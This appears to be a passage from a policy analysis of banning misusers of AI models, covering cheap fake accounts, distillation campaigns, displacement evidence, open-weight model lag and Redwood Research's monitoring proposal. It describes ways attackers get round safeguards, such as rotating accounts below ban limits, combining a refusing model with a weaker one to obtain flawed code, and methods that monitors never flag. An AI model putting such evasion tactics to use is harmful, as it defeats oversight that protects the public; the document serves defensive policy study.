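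The calculation is optimistic for the provider in two ways. Attackers keep what they learned on a banned account, so their attempts probably succeed more often on the hundredth account than on the first. They may also work out the limit and abandon each account after nine tries. They would then need 112 accounts instead of 100, but the provider would never ban any of them. A limit on each account therefore works well only if the provider can also tell which accounts belong to the same attacker.

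### What sets the price of a new account

Many online services ask a new user for little more than an email address or a phone number. University of Cambridge researchers found that in the year to July 2025, sellers charged an average of $0.10 to get a fake account past a phone check with a British number, $0.26 with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. Paid accounts also require a subscription and a payment card, and identity checks require a document belonging to someone.

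Attackers also have to pay for anything that must differ from their last account. If a provider recognizes a reused card, device or network address, it can close the new account before the tenth try, so the attacker has to replace those too. Better detection of linked accounts makes new ones more expensive for attackers without asking anything more of honest users, although it can wrongly connect people who share a household or an office network.

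The best evidence on how much effort determined users will make comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account, and attributed them to three Chinese developers. The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude's capabilities* reports that new accounts replaced banned ones and that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of such accounts every week, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

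These were companies with budgets, and most of their requests looked harmless, so the figures don't show how many accounts a person seeking weapons advice could afford. They do show that bans alone don't make accounts scarce. A lone misuser may be able to buy access from the same kind of reseller, and the provider then sees the reseller's account and not the person. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* notes that a single prompt from a distillation campaign may seem benign, and that the pattern becomes clear only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

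### Displacement in network security and payments

A banned user can give up, switch to a worse substitute or switch to one that is just as good. Let s be the share of banned users who switch, and q the harm they do with the substitute as a share of the harm they would have done with the original. The ban then prevents a fraction 1 − s × q of the harm.

| Outcome | Share who switch | Harm with the substitute | Harm prevented |
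|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Partial displacement | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Real reduction | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The percentages are invented. If the provider banned 100 people, its records would show 100 closed accounts in each row.

Studies of multi-factor authentication can miss displacement. A 2019 Google study of more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack accounts found that login checks relying on the user's own device stopped all the automated attempts and more than 94% of those that began with phishing. Questions about personal facts stopped as few as 10% of the phishing attempts. This is strong evidence that the better checks protect the accounts that have them. But the study covered only Google's login page, so it would have missed attackers who gave up there and targeted someone else's account elsewhere. Some attackers also changed method and stole proof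 of a login that the user had already completed. Microsoft detected 147,000 attempts to use such stolen proof in 2023, 111% more than a year earlier. The rise in detected attempts doesn't measure how many succeeded or how many criminals stopped.

Payment cards offer a longer record. British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards between 2003 and 2006, which made it harder to use a copied or stolen card in a shop. The banking industry's loss figures, in millions of pounds, cover the years before and after the change.

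| Year | Copied, lost, stolen and intercepted cards | Purchases online, by phone or by mail | All card fraud, including identity theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 317 | 151 | 505 |
| 2006 | 183 | 213 | 427 |
| 2008 | 234 | 328 | 610 |
| 2010 | 100 | 227 | 365 |

In 2006 displacement looked partial, since fraud with physical cards had fallen by £134 million and remote fraud had risen by £62 million. By 2008 total losses were higher than before the change, partly because criminals used copied magnetic stripes in countries whose shops did not yet require a chip. By 2010 losses were 28% below the 2004 level, after banks had tightened checks on online purchases and more countries had adopted chips. Online shopping was also growing throughout, so some of the rise in remote fraud would have happened anyway. How well the change seems to have worked depends on the year examined, and the lasting fall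 came after defenders had acted against remote fraud as well as fraud with physical cards.

Police action against "booters" is the closest parallel to banning AI users. Booters are websites that flood a target with traffic for a small fee, and many of their customers have no technical skill. In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 of them. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a study of 122 days of network traffic around the seizure. One service moved to a spare domain it had already registered. Three days after the old domain went down, the new one was among the world's million most visited sites. The researchers found no improvement for victims, probably because the machines that carried the attacks stayed online.

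A team at the University of Cambridge used decoy servers to study the same operation and concluded that attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. The two teams observed different samples of attack traffic, which may explain much of their disagreement. Both results are compatible with a market that shrank for a while and then recovered. The Cambridge team also found that attacks dipped for a much shorter time after the closure of a single booter, which suggests that broader operations have longer effects.

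*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines later seizures, from December 2022 onward. It combines data on visits to the seized sites with millions of attack records and chats on underground forums and Telegram, which together can show customers moving as well as attacks falling. In *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), the researchers suggest that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers and gamers. The same standard suits AI providers, because a ban may well stop most curious users but only inconvenience organized criminals, and an average over both groups would not describe either one accurately.

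### What AI providers report about banned users

The cases AI providers publish tend to show displacement. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. One was "Stop News", an influence operation of probable Russian origin that had returned after an earlier ban. It used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI banned another operation in 2024, and Anthropic later found one on its own service that was linked to the same actor.

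OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a rare view of what happens after a refusal. A user whose account was connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help in planning. The reports also described operators running AI models on their own machines, which no provider can switch off.

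In November 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that malware used by APT28, a Russian military hacking group, sent its requests to an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An account ban by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic would not have affected the malware.

None of this yields a value for s. A provider learns that a banned user has moved only if the user comes back, the user mentions it or another company publishes a matching case, and it has no record of who gave up. What users say about their own activity is also unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators in a case from October 2026 had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned in that case, and the number would not have meant much because one person can run many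 accounts and an office can share one.

OpenAI gives a reason to expect q to be high in most of its cases. It found no evidence that its models had given the cyber operators of 2025 abilities they could not have obtained elsewhere. The operators mostly wanted to work faster, and a slightly weaker model would have done nearly as well. Banning these users probably prevents little harm, but the models were not adding much harm either.

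Some misusers also combine models from different suppliers without being blocked by any of them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested whether a person could get harmful results by combining a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that does not. On one task, the pair produced code with deliberate security flaws 43% of the time, while each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. The strong model never gave a harmful answer. OpenAI's 2025 cases look similar from the provider's side. Its models refused plainly malicious requests but answered innocuous ones, and the users probably put the results together elsewhere.

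Splitting a task this way badly weakens account-level enforcement, because the account on the strong model may have no flags for the provider to count toward a ban. A substitute can also be weaker than the model it replaces, since it only has to handle the part of the task that the stronger model refuses.

### How long a block holds

A user banned by every hosted provider can still download an open-weight model. How long a ban keeps a capability from that user therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

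| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability across many benchmarks | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks on networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

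Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Under this lenient rule, open models lag by four months. If they must score higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

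AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides more useful figures for cyber misuse. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Its tests covered only cyber skills, so they provide no estimate for biology.

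The lag between closed and open models runs from the closed model's release, so a user banned later has a shorter wait for a substitute. If Anthropic had banned someone from Opus 4.6 in March 2026, they would have waited about three months for an open model of similar skill on short tasks. Someone banned in May would have waited a month. The open model would also have been cheaper to use, at an estimated $46 for a long simulated attack compared with $85 for Opus 4.6, and the open models' own safeguards barely hindered AISI.

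Newer evidence suggests that blocking a user from a closed model no longer withholds much for some attacks, but still does for the hardest ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American test in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest exploits. AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

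Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries as a sign that they no longer think it possible to keep powerful offensive tools from malicious users. That may be right in the long run, but a delay of a few months still helps if defenders use it. The bank in the earlier example can patch its server in that time, so the exploit will no longer work once an open model can write it. A delay helps much less where nobody is fixing anything.

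Account enforcement may also affect the lag itself. OpenAI argues that a distilled copy can keep the original model's abilities but lose its safeguards, so accounts that providers fail to close may help build the substitute that banned users turn to. OpenAI tested one part of this by training two versions of a model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity, one with the stronger model's exact reasoning and one with the summaries that ordinary users see. The version trained on the exact reasoning did better initially, but after further training it kept its lead only at the highest computing budget tested. Hiding the reasoning may therefore slow copying somewhat, but nobody has published an estimate of how many months it adds to the lag.

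### Redwood's case for relying on accounts

Account-level enforcement helps most against an attacker who needs many answers, because one detection can end the project. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research in the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, bases its defense on this. It assumes that someone without expertise would need hundreds or thousands of queries to make a biological weapon, and concludes that a provider could prevent such misuse even if skilled users can get past any single model's safeguards.

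Under the proposal, the developer trains the main model without biology data and offers a second version that has this knowledge to users who have shown a passport. The second version costs more, perhaps five times as much. Several AI monitors check each exchange, and some receive only part of it, which makes them harder to fool. Human experts then examine the most suspicious queries. If they find an attempt at bioterrorism, the provider bans the user and informs the FBI.

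Suppose experts can read only 0.1% of queries, and monitors place a skilled attacker's query in that group 5% of the time. The chance of catching the attacker within n queries is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Queries the project needs | Chance that reviewers catch it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A detector that misses 95% of misuse would be useless as an output classifier, but it works for account enforcement, though the result depends almost entirely on how many queries a user makes. Redwood acknowledges that one to 30 very good answers might be enough for some attackers. It doubts this but says it could be a crux, and the table shows why.

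The number of attackers also matters. If 200 people tried, each with a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one got through would be about 70%. Redwood replies that the provider would notice that many attempts, and suggests a rule that the provider shut down the service or greatly improve detection once more than three FBI investigations are open.

The 99.4% figure also assumes that each query is an independent chance to catch the attacker. If one attacker in ten had a method that the monitors never rank as suspicious, the overall chance of detection would fall to about 89%, however many queries the project took. Redwood hopes that attackers would lose their accounts and face investigation before they could develop such a method, but they could practice on open models. Redwood therefore wants teams of biology and AI experts to practice this way and then try to make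 about 50 dangerous queries without a very high probability of detection. The 5% figure needs support from such a test before anyone relies on it.

Review also has to keep pace. Reading 0.1% of conversations in the invented product would mean 10,000 reviews a day, which would take about 100 full-time reviewers at five minutes per review. At the same rate, a separate biology service with 1% of the traffic would need about one reviewer. A user might finish a project while their case waits in the queue, so Redwood proposes pausing users who have many queries under review.

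The argument is weaker for cybercrime. Redwood estimates that limiting damage to $100 million might require keeping criminals below 100,000 queries, which assumes about $1,000 of damage per query and lets enforcement miss many queries. That estimate was plausible when models mainly saved hackers some labor, but it looks optimistic for models that can write working exploits, because one answer might do far more than $1,000 of damage. Redwood also expects that providers may be unable to require identity documents from everyone who uses a general-purpose model, in which case banned criminals can return. It also concedes that the approach does nothing about open models.

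### Bans, identity checks, shared signals and silent monitoring

| Response | What it does to the attacker | When it fails | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | Ends the tries on one account | New accounts are cheap | People banned by mistake |
| Identity check | Raises the price of every new account | Criminals borrow or steal identities, or use another supplier | People who lack documents or need anonymity |
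| Signals shared between providers | Makes it harder to move to another hosted model | The attacker uses an open model or a provider outside the arrangement | People whose mistaken ban follows them |
| Silent monitoring before a ban | May reveal linked accounts | One answer is enough to do the harm | People whose conversations staff read |

In silent monitoring, the provider delays a ban to see what else the user controls, while the layers keep blocking requests. Suppose an attacker has bought 100 accounts and each try has a 0.1% chance of getting a prohibited answer. If the provider bans each account after ten tries, the attacker gets 1,000 tries and a 63% chance of success. If the provider instead watches the first account for 50 tries, finds the other 99 and closes them all together, the chance is 4.9%. But if it watches every account for 50 tries and links none of them, the attacker gets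 5,000 tries and almost certainly succeeds. A provider should delay a ban only where it has shown that it can link accounts, and probably never for requests where a single answer would be dangerous.

Identity checks do the most to raise the price of an account, and they make prosecution possible, but they also turn away honest people. In Google's study of login checks, 52% of legitimate users who faced one failed to sign in at first, although 97% soon got in. Asking for a passport demands more of users than a login check does, and stored documents can leak. Requiring identity checks only for the most dangerous abilities, as Redwood does for biology, limits both problems. Such checks help against displacement only if rival providers of equally capable models require them too.

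Providers already share some signals. OpenAI gave industry partners details of the networks it disrupted in 2025, and it credits Anthropic's published report for its discovery that a banned operation had moved. Sharing can stop banned users from switching to another provider, but they can still use open models, so it is most useful against people who need the strongest hosted models. It also spreads mistaken bans. If three providers each wrongly ban one legitimate user in 10,000 and honor one another's bans, about three users in 10,000 lose all three services. A security researcher among them would have no provider left to turn to, so a company that receives a shared signal should review the account rather than ban it automatically.

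The privacy objection applies to every measure that depends on reading conversations. Redwood argues that users should not expect their queries to powerful models to be private, much as they would not expect privacy in emails to a contractor. That is easier to accept for a specialized biology service than for a general assistant to which people bring medical and legal worries. Clifford points to reports on broad patterns of misuse as a partial remedy, since they spare staff from examining individuals' data. Such reports can show that a campaign exists, but banning a particular person fairly still requires someone to read conversations.

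Rival companies that agree on whom to refuse may run into laws against collective boycotts, and the arrangement could exclude small providers that can't afford identity checks or a review team. Large providers also use bans to protect their business. Distillation may spread dangerous abilities, but it also creates cheaper competitors, and the signals used to detect it could flag a startup that is only comparing models. Providers could reduce this conflict of interest by sharing signals only about defined kinds of severe misuse, such as weapons work and attacks on computer networks, and by attaching the reason to each signal. Each provider would then have to pursue ordinary breaches of its commercial terms separately, at its own expense.
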